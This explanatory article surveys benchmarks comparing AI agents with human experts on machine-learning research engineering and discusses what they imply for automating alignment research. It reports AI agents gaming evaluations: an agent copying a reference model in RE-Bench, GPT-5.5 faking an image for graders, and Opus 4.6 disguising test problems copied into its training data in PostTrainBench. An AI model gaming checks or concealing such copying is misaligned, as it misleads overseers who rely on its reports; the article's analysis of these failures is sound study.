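# How well AI agents do machine-learning research engineering, and what that means for safety research

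## What is being measured, and why it matters for safety research

Since 2024, several groups have given AI systems and human experts the same machine-learning research tasks and compared the results. Machine-learning research, which studies programs that learn from data, is mostly experimental. Researchers change how a model learns, run the changed version, and check whether the model improved. The AI systems being tested are agents, which are language models that can run code and use tools over many steps to finish a task by themselves. How well agents do this work matters for how fast AI develops, because the same work produces the next models. It also matters for AI safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend and to limit the damage when they don't, because much of that research consists of the same kind of experiments.

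### What a researcher does all week

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports hour-long interviews with eight researchers and engineers, three of whom worked or had recently worked at large AI companies. They described a cycle in which a researcher picks a question, forms a hypothesis, plans an experiment, writes and debugs the code, runs it, reads the results, and starts again. Throughout, researchers also talk to colleagues and study earlier work. Several interviewees treated the formal write-up as an afterthought.

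Suppose a researcher has a fine-tuning script that takes an hour to run, and she wants to make it faster without making the resulting model less accurate. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples, so that it gets good at a particular job. She guesses that the processor sits idle while it waits for data, so she decides to time each stage of the script and writes the code to do it. The guess looks right, so she writes a new data loader that fetches examples in advance. It crashes. She fixes it, and the script now runs faster, but accuracy has dropped by a point. She runs both versions five times to see whether the loader caused the drop or it was just variation between runs, and then writes down what worked.

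Research engineering is the practical part of research: writing, running, debugging and improving experiments. Owen distinguishes building a first working version of something new from tuning an existing system on a measurable property such as speed, and the script is an example of tuning. The stages don't stay in order, because a bug needs its own hypothesis and small experiment, which starts a smaller cycle inside the main one. One interviewee expected about five rounds of debugging for a single fairly complex method.

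Six of the eight people interviewed stressed that planning and the choice of hypothesis matter enormously to a project, yet their accounts suggest that this work takes little dedicated time. All eight called engineering and debugging time-consuming. An agent that could do only the engineering would therefore take over much of the working week but leave most of the consequential decisions to people.

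### Agents, scaffolds and scores

A language model by itself produces only text. To work on the script it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and memory. The scaffold passes the task to the model, runs whatever command the model writes, returns the output (an error message, a timing), and repeats until the model stops or the budget runs out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together. A weak score may therefore be due to the scaffold. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, list sensitivity to the scaffold among the reasons why results from different set-ups are hard to compare.

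An agent's results also vary from one attempt to the next. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³) and a more than 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Which figure matters depends on whether anyone can tell the good attempts from the bad ones. This is easy for the fine-tuning script, because the researcher can time all three versions, test their accuracy and keep the best.

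That makes the script a verifiable task, meaning that a program can score the result quickly and reliably. Verifiable tasks are convenient for testers and are also the easiest for developers to train models on, because reinforcement learning requires a score. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, credits this method with recent gains in coding and mathematics. It adds that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

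Open-ended research is work on a question with no ready score, such as "Why did this model get worse at arithmetic after we fine-tuned it on legal documents?" The researcher must choose what to try and judge what counts as an answer. Nobody can write a program to grade the answer without already knowing it. Plenty of work falls between open-ended research and work with a ready score. Even the script requires someone to judge how much lost accuracy is too much, but in a test somebody has made that judgement before the agent starts.

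A score can also mislead. Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the task was meant to achieve. If the scoring program checks only the running time and the final accuracy, an agent could make the script faster by having it load a finished model from disk and skip the training. The script would score very well but be useless to the researcher. A score can understate performance too. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better outcome than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test marked this as a failure.

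### Four ways to compare agents with people

The simplest comparison is to give a person and an agent the same task, computer and time budget, say eight hours each on the fine-tuning script, and see whose script runs faster. This measures a difference in the quality of finished work, but the result applies only to that time budget and those people. An agent writes code much faster than a person does, so it might lead after two hours and still lose over two weeks if the person keeps learning from failures and the agent does not. Chan and colleagues note that the gap will vary with the participants' expertise, and that human performance is harder to reproduce than an agent's. If the organisers have already chosen the question and built the scoring program, the test covers the middle of the research cycle and provides little evidence about the beginning or the end.

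A second approach measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person to complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a large collection of tasks, has models attempt the same ones, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. This makes it possible to compare very different tasks, and models released years apart, on one scale. The measure is easy to misread, however. METR (2026) explained in January that the horizon is the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not the length of time it can work independently, and that when a model does solve a task, it is usually much quicker than the person was.

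Some of the human times are unreliable. In the LessWrong forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) observes that METR's original analysis averages the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. This leaves out the people who failed and doesn't account for how few attempts some tasks had. Where no human succeeded, the time is an estimate. A more basic limit is that length is only one kind of difficulty. A day of routine conversion work counts the same as a day spent working out why an experiment failed.

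Experts can grade work that no program can score. Of the four comparisons, only this one assesses open-ended research directly. METR used it in November 2026, when its staff scored evaluations that AI models had designed. Anthropic calls human grading the gold standard but notes that it is slow and expensive and often needs scarce specialists. Experts may disagree about whether research is complete or even correct. They may also grade a paper differently if they know a machine wrote it, or reward good prose when they are in a hurry.

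*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, gives a reason for caution about using another model as the grader to save human effort, though it studies freelance work and not machine-learning research. The organisation built an automated judge and calibrated it so that its acceptance rate on four older models matched the human graders' rate, but the judge badly overrated the work of two newer models. For one deliverable in the study, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a 3D model, and catching that takes a grader careful enough to open the model file.

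The remaining comparison keeps the person and measures the speed-up, or how many times faster people reach a given result with AI than without it, or than with an earlier model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot much like the example above. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Random assignment matters because the most motivated or skilled people might otherwise pick the newer model. Because the pilot compares two models, it does not show how either group would have done without AI.

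Studies that do include a no-AI condition have had trouble recruiting for it. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing share of software developers would not agree to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour and on tasks they chose themselves. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The study was therefore losing the people and tasks that AI helps most, so its estimate of how much AI helps would tend to be too low.

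An accurate speed-up can still mislead about value. In an analysis published in May 2026, METR distinguished three gains from AI, which can differ widely: the speed-up on the tasks people did before they had AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. For example, if an agent draws charts twenty times faster, a researcher might make fifty a week instead of three. Her speed-up on the new mix of tasks is enormous, but the value of her work rises much less, because most of those charts would not have been worth an afternoon of her time.

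### The claim about safety research

Many people who follow these tests do so because they hope that supervised agents at about human level, or somewhat below it, could do a useful amount of safety work before anyone builds systems far more capable than people. This hope depends on much of that work being empirical and incremental, made up of experiments that a competent research engineer could run.

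Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to act on the aims people intend for them), gives a recent version of this argument in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argues that the nearer goal is a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and that those researchers can trust to do it well, and that nobody has to align a superintelligence directly. Researchers could read and understand the model's work because it would be at human level and in their own field. If people can work out how to align more powerful systems, then a human-level automated researcher can too.

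Leike's argument leans on measurement. In several areas of alignment research, he says, progress already comes with a number. One such number is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which applies when a strong model has to learn from a supervisor weaker than itself:

PGR = (strong model's score with the method − weak supervisor's own score) / (strong model's score with full supervision − weak supervisor's own score)

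If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model scores 80% with full supervision, and training with only the weak supervisor gets the strong model to 75%, the PGR is 0.75. An agent can try to raise the PGR much as it would try to make a script run faster. In a more applied case, Anthropic researchers had agents devise further training to make a model less prone to deception, sycophancy and similar failures without losing its abilities.

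Leike concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, including automated alignment research as a whole. But he argues that agents may be able to make up for poor taste with quantity, by trying many things, filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones. He also says that decisions requiring taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time, so automating the engineering alone would let the same people get far more done.

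Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is also hopeful but divides research into finer categories. Some work has a clear metric that either improves or doesn't. Other work resembles normal science, where people ask whether a result is interesting and whether the hypothesis fits the data. Conceptual research can't be tested by experiment or formal proof, so people have to evaluate it by thinking about it. He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, which is harder to judge than work with a clear metric, but which humans have a good record of judging. Their record with conceptual research is much poorer. He proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to improve the methods for checking everything else.

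The opposing worry is that the parts agents do well are not the parts that matter most. If engineering fills 80% of a project's hours and agents make it ten times faster, the whole project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the engineering took no time, the project would go only five times faster. These figures also assume that the other fifth of the work goes as well as it did before. One of Owen's interviewees doubted that assumption, arguing that when the work is really new, writing the code yourself and seeing every decision in it helps you understand the result.

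Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, warns against "streetlighting", or extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure. This risk is greater in safety research, because the model being studied may interfere with the measurement. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety may therefore be harder to accelerate than capabilities, since a model that hides its misbehaviour can look like one that has improved.

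A reader commenting on Leike's essay questions the division of labour. Leike's plan requires most of the judgement to be in a few places where a supervisor can look, but the commenter thinks it is spread through the engineering too. An agent that writes a new codebase makes dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot, how to lay out the code so that others can follow it, and which odd patterns to mention. These are too many for anyone to check. Human science catches errors in such judgements partly because different groups make different mistakes, but many copies of one model may all make the same one.

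## RE-Bench: agents and human experts on the same seven tasks

METR made the first direct comparison of this kind in November 2024 with RE-Bench, short for Research Engineering Benchmark. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gave human experts and AI agents the same seven machine-learning problems and the same computers. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. Newer models have long since overtaken both, so the original scores don't reflect what current agents can do, but AI companies and METR still use the tasks.

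METR designed the test to support the inference that if agents do much worse than experts who have the same resources, they probably can't take over those experts' research. Agents that match the experts still might not be able to take over, because the tasks leave out parts of the job, such as choosing the research question.

### The seven tasks

Each task starts from a solution that works but leaves a lot of room for improvement. The person or agent gets a machine with up to six H100s, which are Nvidia processors (GPUs) for heavy machine-learning work, and tries to improve the solution as much as possible before time runs out. The tasks are:

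- Optimize LLM Foundry: make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it does.
- Optimize a Kernel: make a small piece of GPU code run faster while it still computes the same function.
- Scaling Law Experiment: use small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one.
- Fix Embedding: repair a language model with a corrupted embedding layer, the table that turns each piece of text into numbers.
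- Restricted Architecture: build a language model without standard operations such as division and exponentiation.
- Finetune GPT-2 for QA: use reinforcement learning to make a small, old language model better at answering questions.
- Scaffolding for Rust CodeContest: write the prompts and software that get GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, to solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust.

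Neev Parikh, who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Can AIs do AI R&D?*) that METR wanted tasks on which people could make some progress quickly but would not reach the maximum in eight hours. It also wanted tasks with no ready answer on the internet, which is why a few of them are odd. One task asks for a language model that avoids division. Nobody needs such a model, but the restriction rules out the standard tricks, so participants have to find substitutes. In Fix Embedding, entries have been swapped so that the numbers for "dog" now belong to some other word, and anyone who works out the swaps can undo the damage completely.

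The kernel task works like most of the others. A kernel is a short program that runs on a GPU and computes one function. Its speed depends heavily on how it arranges data in memory, because a GPU can spend more time fetching numbers than doing arithmetic with them. Participants receive a simple, slow kernel that gives correct answers, along with tests to check that any replacement gives the same ones. They write a new version, test it, time it and try again. They can use any tools they like, including CUDA, which is Nvidia's programming system, and Triton, a somewhat higher-level language for writing kernels. The task's author used Triton, and so did the people and agents with the best solutions.

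The scaling-law task is closer to an experiment. As developers put more computing into training a model, its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) tends to fall along a smooth curve. AI companies rely on such curves because they can't afford to repeat their largest training runs with different settings. In the task, a fixed amount of computing forces a tradeoff between two settings, much as a larger model leaves less computing for a long training run. Participants may train only models much smaller than the target. One sensible approach is to train several small models with the same amount of computing, find the settings that give the lowest loss, and repeat this with a few other amounts. The best settings shift as computing grows, and the participant extends that trend to the target size. Participants then submit their prediction of the best settings and the loss they would produce.

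Participants can check their score at any time on most of the tasks. The scaling-law task is an exception, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes, because a visible score would let an agent find the answer by guessing.

### What a score of 1 means

Seconds, losses and win rates can't go into one average, so METR converts them to a common scale. The starting solution scores 0. A score of 1 means that the participant did as well as the reference solution, which the task's author wrote. Parikh agreed with his interviewer that the scale between them is roughly linear:

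score = (starting result − new result) / (starting result − reference result)

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives running times for the fine-tuning task. The starting script takes 300 seconds and the reference solution takes 94, a saving of 206 seconds. A script that runs in 197 seconds saves half as much, 103 seconds, and scores 0.5. Google DeepMind's model got the running time down to 47 seconds, which saves 253 seconds and scores 253/206, or about 1.23. The model card describes this result as double the human baseline score, which matches the ratio of the two running times (94/47) but not the linear scale, so comparing running times is safer.

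Two features of the scale affect how to read an average score. First, a score of 1 is a demanding target for someone with eight hours, because task authors typically spent several days on their reference solutions, and sometimes about a week. A participant with a better idea than the author's can still score above 1. Second, the first improvements are, by design, much easier than the later ones. Moving from 0 to 0.3 may take one obvious fix, while moving from 0.9 to 1.2 may take an idea that the author missed.

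### The human experts

METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. Some of the experts were professional contacts of METR's staff, including people with experience at leading AI companies. Others were graduate students from top PhD programmes, or applicants for engineering jobs at METR who had passed earlier hiring rounds. METR tried to match people to tasks, so that someone with a lot of fine-tuning experience would get a fine-tuning problem. Participants could browse the internet and use language models.

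After a full working day, the experts had improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and had matched or beaten the reference solution in 24%.

The human experts were skilled, but Parikh did not think they were the best in the world. Experts METR found through professional contacts generally did better than the rest, and METR had little access to top engineers at AI companies or to GPU specialists at firms like Nvidia. He expected that the agents would have ranked lower if the sample had included such people. Each task also has only about ten human attempts on average, so one unusually good or bad attempt can noticeably shift its human score.

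### One long attempt or many short ones

An agent given eight hours can split them into several attempts, such as four of two hours or sixteen of half an hour, starting from scratch each time and keeping the attempt that scores highest. Researchers call this best-of-k, where k is the number of attempts. The comparison with people stays fair because every attempt, including the failures, counts towards the eight hours.

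The method helps most when an agent usually fails but occasionally does very well. Suppose an agent scores 0 on 90% of attempts and 0.8 on the other 10%. Its average score on a single attempt is 0.08. With sixteen attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, and the average best score rises to about 0.65, even though the agent is no more skilled.

Wijk and colleagues found that most agent solutions scored close to 0 but a few were very good, and that agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. According to Parikh, sixteen fresh half-hour attempts did much better than one eight-hour attempt. The agents tended to get stuck on their first approach, so starting from scratch was more useful than letting them continue.

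The best way to divide the time depended on the model and its scaffold. METR tried its own simple scaffold, Modular, which let the model run commands and look through files freely, and AIDE, an open-source scaffold that searches through alternative versions of a single Python file. The newer of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in Modular with half-hour attempts, while o1-preview did best in AIDE with two-hour attempts. Parikh was reluctant to conclude much from the difference and thought a third scaffold might break the pattern.

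Best-of-k requires a score that identifies the best attempt and a task that can be restarted from scratch. RE-Bench mostly provides both. Open-ended research lacks such a score. Some other work involves steps that are hard to undo, so it may allow only one attempt.

### Agents ahead at two hours, people ahead at 32

METR then compared the best agents with the experts at different total time budgets, and the order reversed as the budget grew.

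| Total time per task | How METR counted the human time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | The score two hours into a longer attempt | Best agents scored about four times as high as people |
| 8 hours | One full attempt | People narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The best of four people's full attempts | People scored about twice as high as the best agent |

The two-hour result is the weakest part of the comparison. The experts knew they had eight hours and planned accordingly. They spent much of the first two hours reading the code, looking up common approaches and working out what the problem was, so they had produced little by then. Agents often wrote a first solution within minutes. Experts told to finish in two hours might have skipped some of the reading and scored higher.

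Reading the code helped the human experts later in the day, which is why their scores rose so steeply between two and eight hours. Someone who understands the code can learn from a failed attempt and choose a better approach. The agents could do this to some extent, but they often returned to the same idea.

Nobody worked for 32 hours, so METR estimated the 32-hour human score by repeatedly drawing four people at random from those who had done the task, taking the best of their four scores, and averaging the results. The human curve kept rising beyond eight hours because only some experts found the important idea, and a larger group is more likely to include one who did. Attempts by one model may have more in common, which could partly explain why agents gained less from the extra time.

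The factor of two at 32 hours compares the best of four independent experts with the best of many agent attempts. It is weak evidence about what one person could do in four working days. That person would remember what had already failed, which should help, but might also spend most of the time on the wrong idea. To find out, METR would have had to pay people for much longer attempts.

### The kernel that beat every expert

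The agents' most striking success was on the kernel task. Agents running on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found two different solutions, both faster than any kernel written by the nine human experts on that task. A METR employee later combined ideas from the human and agent solutions into an even faster kernel.

The result shows that an agent could sometimes outperform skilled people at a highly technical job, even in 2024. But the job suited agents unusually well, because the program was small, the goal was a single number, and the tests caught wrong answers immediately. Kernel writing is also a narrow specialism, and Parikh thought GPU engineers were among the people METR couldn't reach. The nine machine-learning experts are a reasonable sample of the people who might have to write a kernel at an AI company, but the best kernel writers might have beaten the agents.

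### Why the test could mislead in either direction

Wijk and colleagues warn that their results may overstate how well agents could do real research. Their tasks are smaller than real projects, with clearer goals and faster feedback. Most of the code for a task is in one self-contained codebase, whereas a research engineer at a company has to change code that other people depend on. Seven tasks are also too few to represent the whole field, as Parikh acknowledged, and most of them suit repeated attempts. One agent also cheated on the fine-tuning task by copying the finished reference model and skipping the training.

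Other features could make the agents look worse than they were. METR had put only limited effort into their scaffolds and expected better ones to raise the scores a lot. The agents often left GPUs idle, and they started each new attempt without anything they had learned in the last one. Their labour also cost much less than the experts', so they could have made many more attempts if both groups had been given equal money instead of equal time.

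In December 2024, Parikh said he would not be very surprised if agents matched people during 2025 when both had eight hours. He was less sure how widely the result would apply. If agents reached human level through clever use of repeated attempts, the result might not carry over to work that has no score and allows only one try.

### Where scores stand in 2026

Agents' scores have risen a lot since then. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported results for Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, omitting the two that needed internet access. It gave the model 32 hours on each task, divided into sixteen two-hour attempts, and used METR's Modular scaffold with small changes. It took the best of the sixteen scores on most tasks, but used the average on the scaling-law task because the agent can't see its scores there and so couldn't pick its best attempt.

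By February 2026, Google DeepMind had reported average scores of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both above the level of the reference solutions. Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench as an early warning that a model might speed up AI development. Neither model reached the company's alert threshold, so that threshold must be above 1.27. The company argues that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that scores low on it is unlikely to speed up progress much, but this is reassuring only while scores stay low.

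METR uses RE-Bench tasks in its time-horizon estimates, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists the RE-Bench paper among the sources on task design. METR has released the logs of its runs for those estimates. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* tabulates the share of successful runs for each model: 1% for o1-preview, 9% for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6.

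These figures are binarised, so each run counts as a success if its score passes a set threshold and as a failure otherwise. If the threshold were 0.8, a run that scored 0.81 would count the same as one that scored 2. Opus 4.6's 97% therefore shows that the model clears the threshold very reliably. It doesn't show by how much, or whether the model would beat the strongest of the human experts. A score this high also leaves almost no room for a better model to show an improvement.

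Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 in Google DeepMind's tests but succeeded in only 35% of the runs in METR's logs. The two sets of tasks were different, and so was the scoring. Google DeepMind mostly counted the best of sixteen attempts, whereas METR's logs give a success rate over separate runs, so a model that does very well once in every few attempts will look excellent on the first measure and mediocre on the second. For the same reason, o1-preview could help produce one of the record-breaking kernels and still have a success rate of 1%.

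The later scores may also be higher partly because the newer models' training data included solutions. METR published the tasks and transcripts of the agents' work in 2024, after the original models were tested. These results don't show whether the newer models were trained on that material.

Nobody seems to have repeated the human experts' runs at long time budgets. The Stanford table lists only AI models, and Google DeepMind reused the human scores from the 2024 study. The experts in that study could use the language models of 2024, so anyone running it again would have to decide whether experts may use today's agents. An expert allowed to use them could hand most of the task to the system she is supposed to be competing against. But if the organisers banned them, they could face the same trouble that METR had with software developers, many of whom refused to work without AI.

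## Kaggle contests, paper replication, post-training and training-speed records

METR recruited 61 experts to get the human scores for RE-Bench. Most other tests of research engineering avoid that expense by using existing human results, such as the leaderboard of a finished contest or a published paper. This gives testers far more human work to compare against, some of it by the best people in the field. But those people had different deadlines, computers and goals from the agent's, so it is harder to say what an agent has shown by matching them.

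### Medals in old Kaggle contests

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The organisers publish a dataset and a scoring rule, and Kaggle ranks entrants by how well their models predict data they haven't seen. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, October 2024) turned 75 finished contests into a test for agents. The contests include predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade and finding ink on ancient scrolls. An agent gets the contest's description and data, a machine with one mid-range GPU, and 24 hours. It can check that its file of predictions has a valid format, but it never sees its score.

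The agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the original leaderboard. Bronze requires a place in the top 40% if fewer than 250 teams entered, the top 100 if 250 to 999 did, and the top 10% if there were more. Only about twelve teams in a contest of 1,000 get gold. The headline score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, who built the test at OpenAI, found only nine people who had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests, so a high score takes unusual breadth.

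The best agent at release ran on o1-preview and won medals in 16.9% of attempts. By August 2026, *ScienceFlow* (2026) had reached 70.2%, averaged over three 24-hour runs. In November, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48, or 53 and 57 of the 75 contests. Each of those two results comes from a single run.

The highest entry on OpenAI's *MLE-bench* leaderboard, from February 2026, scored 77.8%, but OpenAI marked it as exploiting leaked answers. Several of the contests contain such leaks. One involves predicting which requests for free pizza will succeed, and its data include the giver's username, which reveals the outcome. OpenAI has left the faulty contests in place until a second version of the test, because fixing them now would invalidate the existing entries. The best entries without the mark scored 61.3%. Even these may have used leaks,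 since OpenAI adds the mark only when an agent's developers say that it uses one.

Medals are also a crude measure. *MLE-World* (2026) cites a contest to spot cacti in aerial photographs, where 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0, so an agent that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. On a hard contest, an agent can improve a lot and still fall short of bronze. In the paper's experiments on 17 contests, one agent won gold twice as often as another but finished lower on average, partly because it more often failed to submit a valid answer. *MLE-World* therefore ranks agents mainly by the average share of human teams they beat.

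Agents and human entrants don't compete on equal terms. The humans often had weeks or months, while an agent normally gets a day. Extra time has helped agents only a little so far. The score of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rose from 8.7% with 24 hours to 11.8% with 100. Extra attempts helped more, and o1-preview's score doubled to 34.1% when one medal in eight attempts was enough. Agents also have the advantage of using today's methods and pretrained models in contests that may be many years old. The human entrants vary in skill because anyone can enter a Kaggle contest. Finishing in the top 40% of a small contest is therefore a modest achievement, while winning a gold medal in a large one means beating specialists.

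The answers may also be in the models' training data, because winners usually explain their methods in public. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o was with each contest's pages and found no link with its results. They also rewrote every description to hide which contest it came from, and the medal rate barely changed (8.4%, against 8.5% with the original descriptions). This is decent evidence, but only about GPT-4o. An agent could also reuse a winner's general strategy without copying anything a plagiarism detector would catch. Some newer agents search the web and research papers as they work, which makes it even harder to separate their own ideas from published solutions.

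An agent can also carry over lessons from earlier work. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes an agent that won medals in 40.9% of the 22 easiest contests when it had no stored lessons, and in 77.3% after several rounds of storing and reusing what it had learned. This is fair, since regular Kaggle entrants also learn from one contest to the next, but it means the medal rates of two agents on the same model can differ by almost a factor of two.

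I would put more weight on the trend than on any one of these numbers.

The medal rate has more than quadrupled in two years, and leaks in a handful of contests can't explain the increase. The increase shows that agents have become good at building models once somebody has defined the problem, cleaned the data and chosen the metric.

MLRC-Bench uses a different kind of contest, in which machine-learning researchers competed to invent new methods. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MLRC-Bench* page gives results for seven agents on seven tasks from these contests, and the best agent averages only 0.17. That average is hard to interpret because some scores measure improvement over a starting solution and others are relative to the top human entry. The page also doesn't name the agents, so their age is unknown. Still, the low scores fit the idea that agents find it harder to invent a method than to apply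 one.

### Reproducing and replicating papers

CORE-Bench, released in September 2024, tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results from the researchers' own code. The agent has to install the right software, get the code to run, and use the output to answer set questions. Clark reports in *Automating AI Research* that the best agent at release scored about 21.5% on the hardest tasks. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5%, and one of the test's creators declared the test solved.

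Agents are scored against the published result, regardless of how long the work takes them or would take a person. A score of 95.5% therefore means that an agent can do this chore reliably, but not that it does it better or faster than a graduate student would. The chore is still useful, because much research starts with getting someone else's code to run, and safety researchers often need to check a result before they build on it.

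PaperBench is much harder, because the agent has to write the code itself. OpenAI released it in April 2025 with 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, the agent must build the experiments from the written description, run them and reproduce the results. Each paper has a rubric, written with help from its researchers, that divides the work into small items, for a total of 8,316 across all the papers. A language model grades the items. The best agent at release, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%.

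OpenAI also had people with PhD-level training in machine learning try to replicate a few of the papers. On three of them, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for an agent running on o1. The agent led in the early hours and people overtook it after about a day, much as they did on RE-Bench. But the sample is very small, and taking the best of three attempts raises the human score. A score of 100% would be far above what a skilled person manages in two days.

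The rubric gives credit for partial work, which is sensible because full replication is so hard. An agent can earn points for correct code even if the experiment never produces the paper's result. Two replications with the same score can therefore differ a lot in value, because a researcher who wants to know whether a finding holds up needs that result, and a replication that scores 40% may not provide it.

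### Training a small model to follow instructions

Developers build a chatbot by training a base model to predict text, then training it further to follow instructions and answer questions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) has agents do this second stage, called post-training. An agent gets a small base model, a target test (such as school mathematics or writing code), one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours, but no starting code or training data. The benchmark pairs each of four base models with each of seven target tests, giving 28 combinations.

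The human baseline is the official version of each small model, post-trained by the company that made it. These versions average 51.1%, while the base models average 7.5% before post-training. In March 2026 the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2% for an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system, which runs the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in a scaffold designed for post-training. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in a general-purpose scaffold.

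| Target test | Base models | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.7 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 1.5 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
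| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

TrainExplorer closed about 72% of the gap between the base models and the official versions: (39.0 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5). That overstates how much the models learned, because base models can often produce the right answer but write it in the wrong format. On the science test they score 8.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, the base models average 18.1%. Measured from that baseline, the best agent in March closed only about 15% of the gap, and TrainExplorer closed about 63%. Rank and colleagues expected scores up to about 30% to be fairly easy to reach, since teaching the format would account for most of the gain, and expected further progress to need better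 methods, but agents have now passed 30%.

The comparison with the official versions is unfair in both directions. Companies have expert teams and use thousands of GPU hours for post-training, while the agent has ten hours on one GPU. But a company needs a single model that can chat, write code, handle several languages and refuse dangerous requests, while the agent can train a separate model for each test and ignore everything else. This explains why agents did best on function calling, where the answer has a strict format and a program can check it. Even in March, an agent got one of Google's small models to 89% on that test, compared with 67% for Google's own version, though the agent's version would make a poor general assistant.

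Rank and colleagues also found a lot of cheating. They had a language model audit the code and data from each run, and any run it flagged received the base model's score. In the later part of their evaluation, the auditor flagged training on test material 23 times, across five agents. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, received 12 of those flags in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent submitted the official model as its own work after its training runs kept failing. Such an auditor will miss some cheating and may flag some honest runs, so the scores are uncertain by an unknown amount.

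### Speed records that anyone can challenge

In a speedrun, people compete to train a model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Each record-holder publishes their code, which the next challenger can start from. The current record therefore combines the useful work of everyone who has taken part, so it is much harder to beat than the work of one expert with eight hours. The public history of records also shows who contributed what.

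The best-known example is the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy at predicting text as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, 77 records brought the time down from 45 minutes to 1.4. People made the most important advances. Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 in October 2024, and developers have since used it to train some very large models. In November 2024, someone saved another 8% by adding extra connections between distant layers, an idea from a 2015 image-processing design.

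Four of the more recent records credit AI systems. One system replaced slow Python loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%. Another merged two GPU operations to avoid sending the intermediate result to memory, which gained about 0.9%. An experienced programmer would recognise both as standard tricks. Rank and colleagues mention a separate test, based on the same speedrun, in which the best agents recovered only 46% of the human speed-up even with hints.

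Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, got a similar result in March 2026 when he left an agent to improve his small training program. Over about two days it tried some 700 changes and found around 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by about 11%. Most of these improvements were adjustments to settings. Karpathy had missed them himself and said they were real, but he did not consider them groundbreaking.

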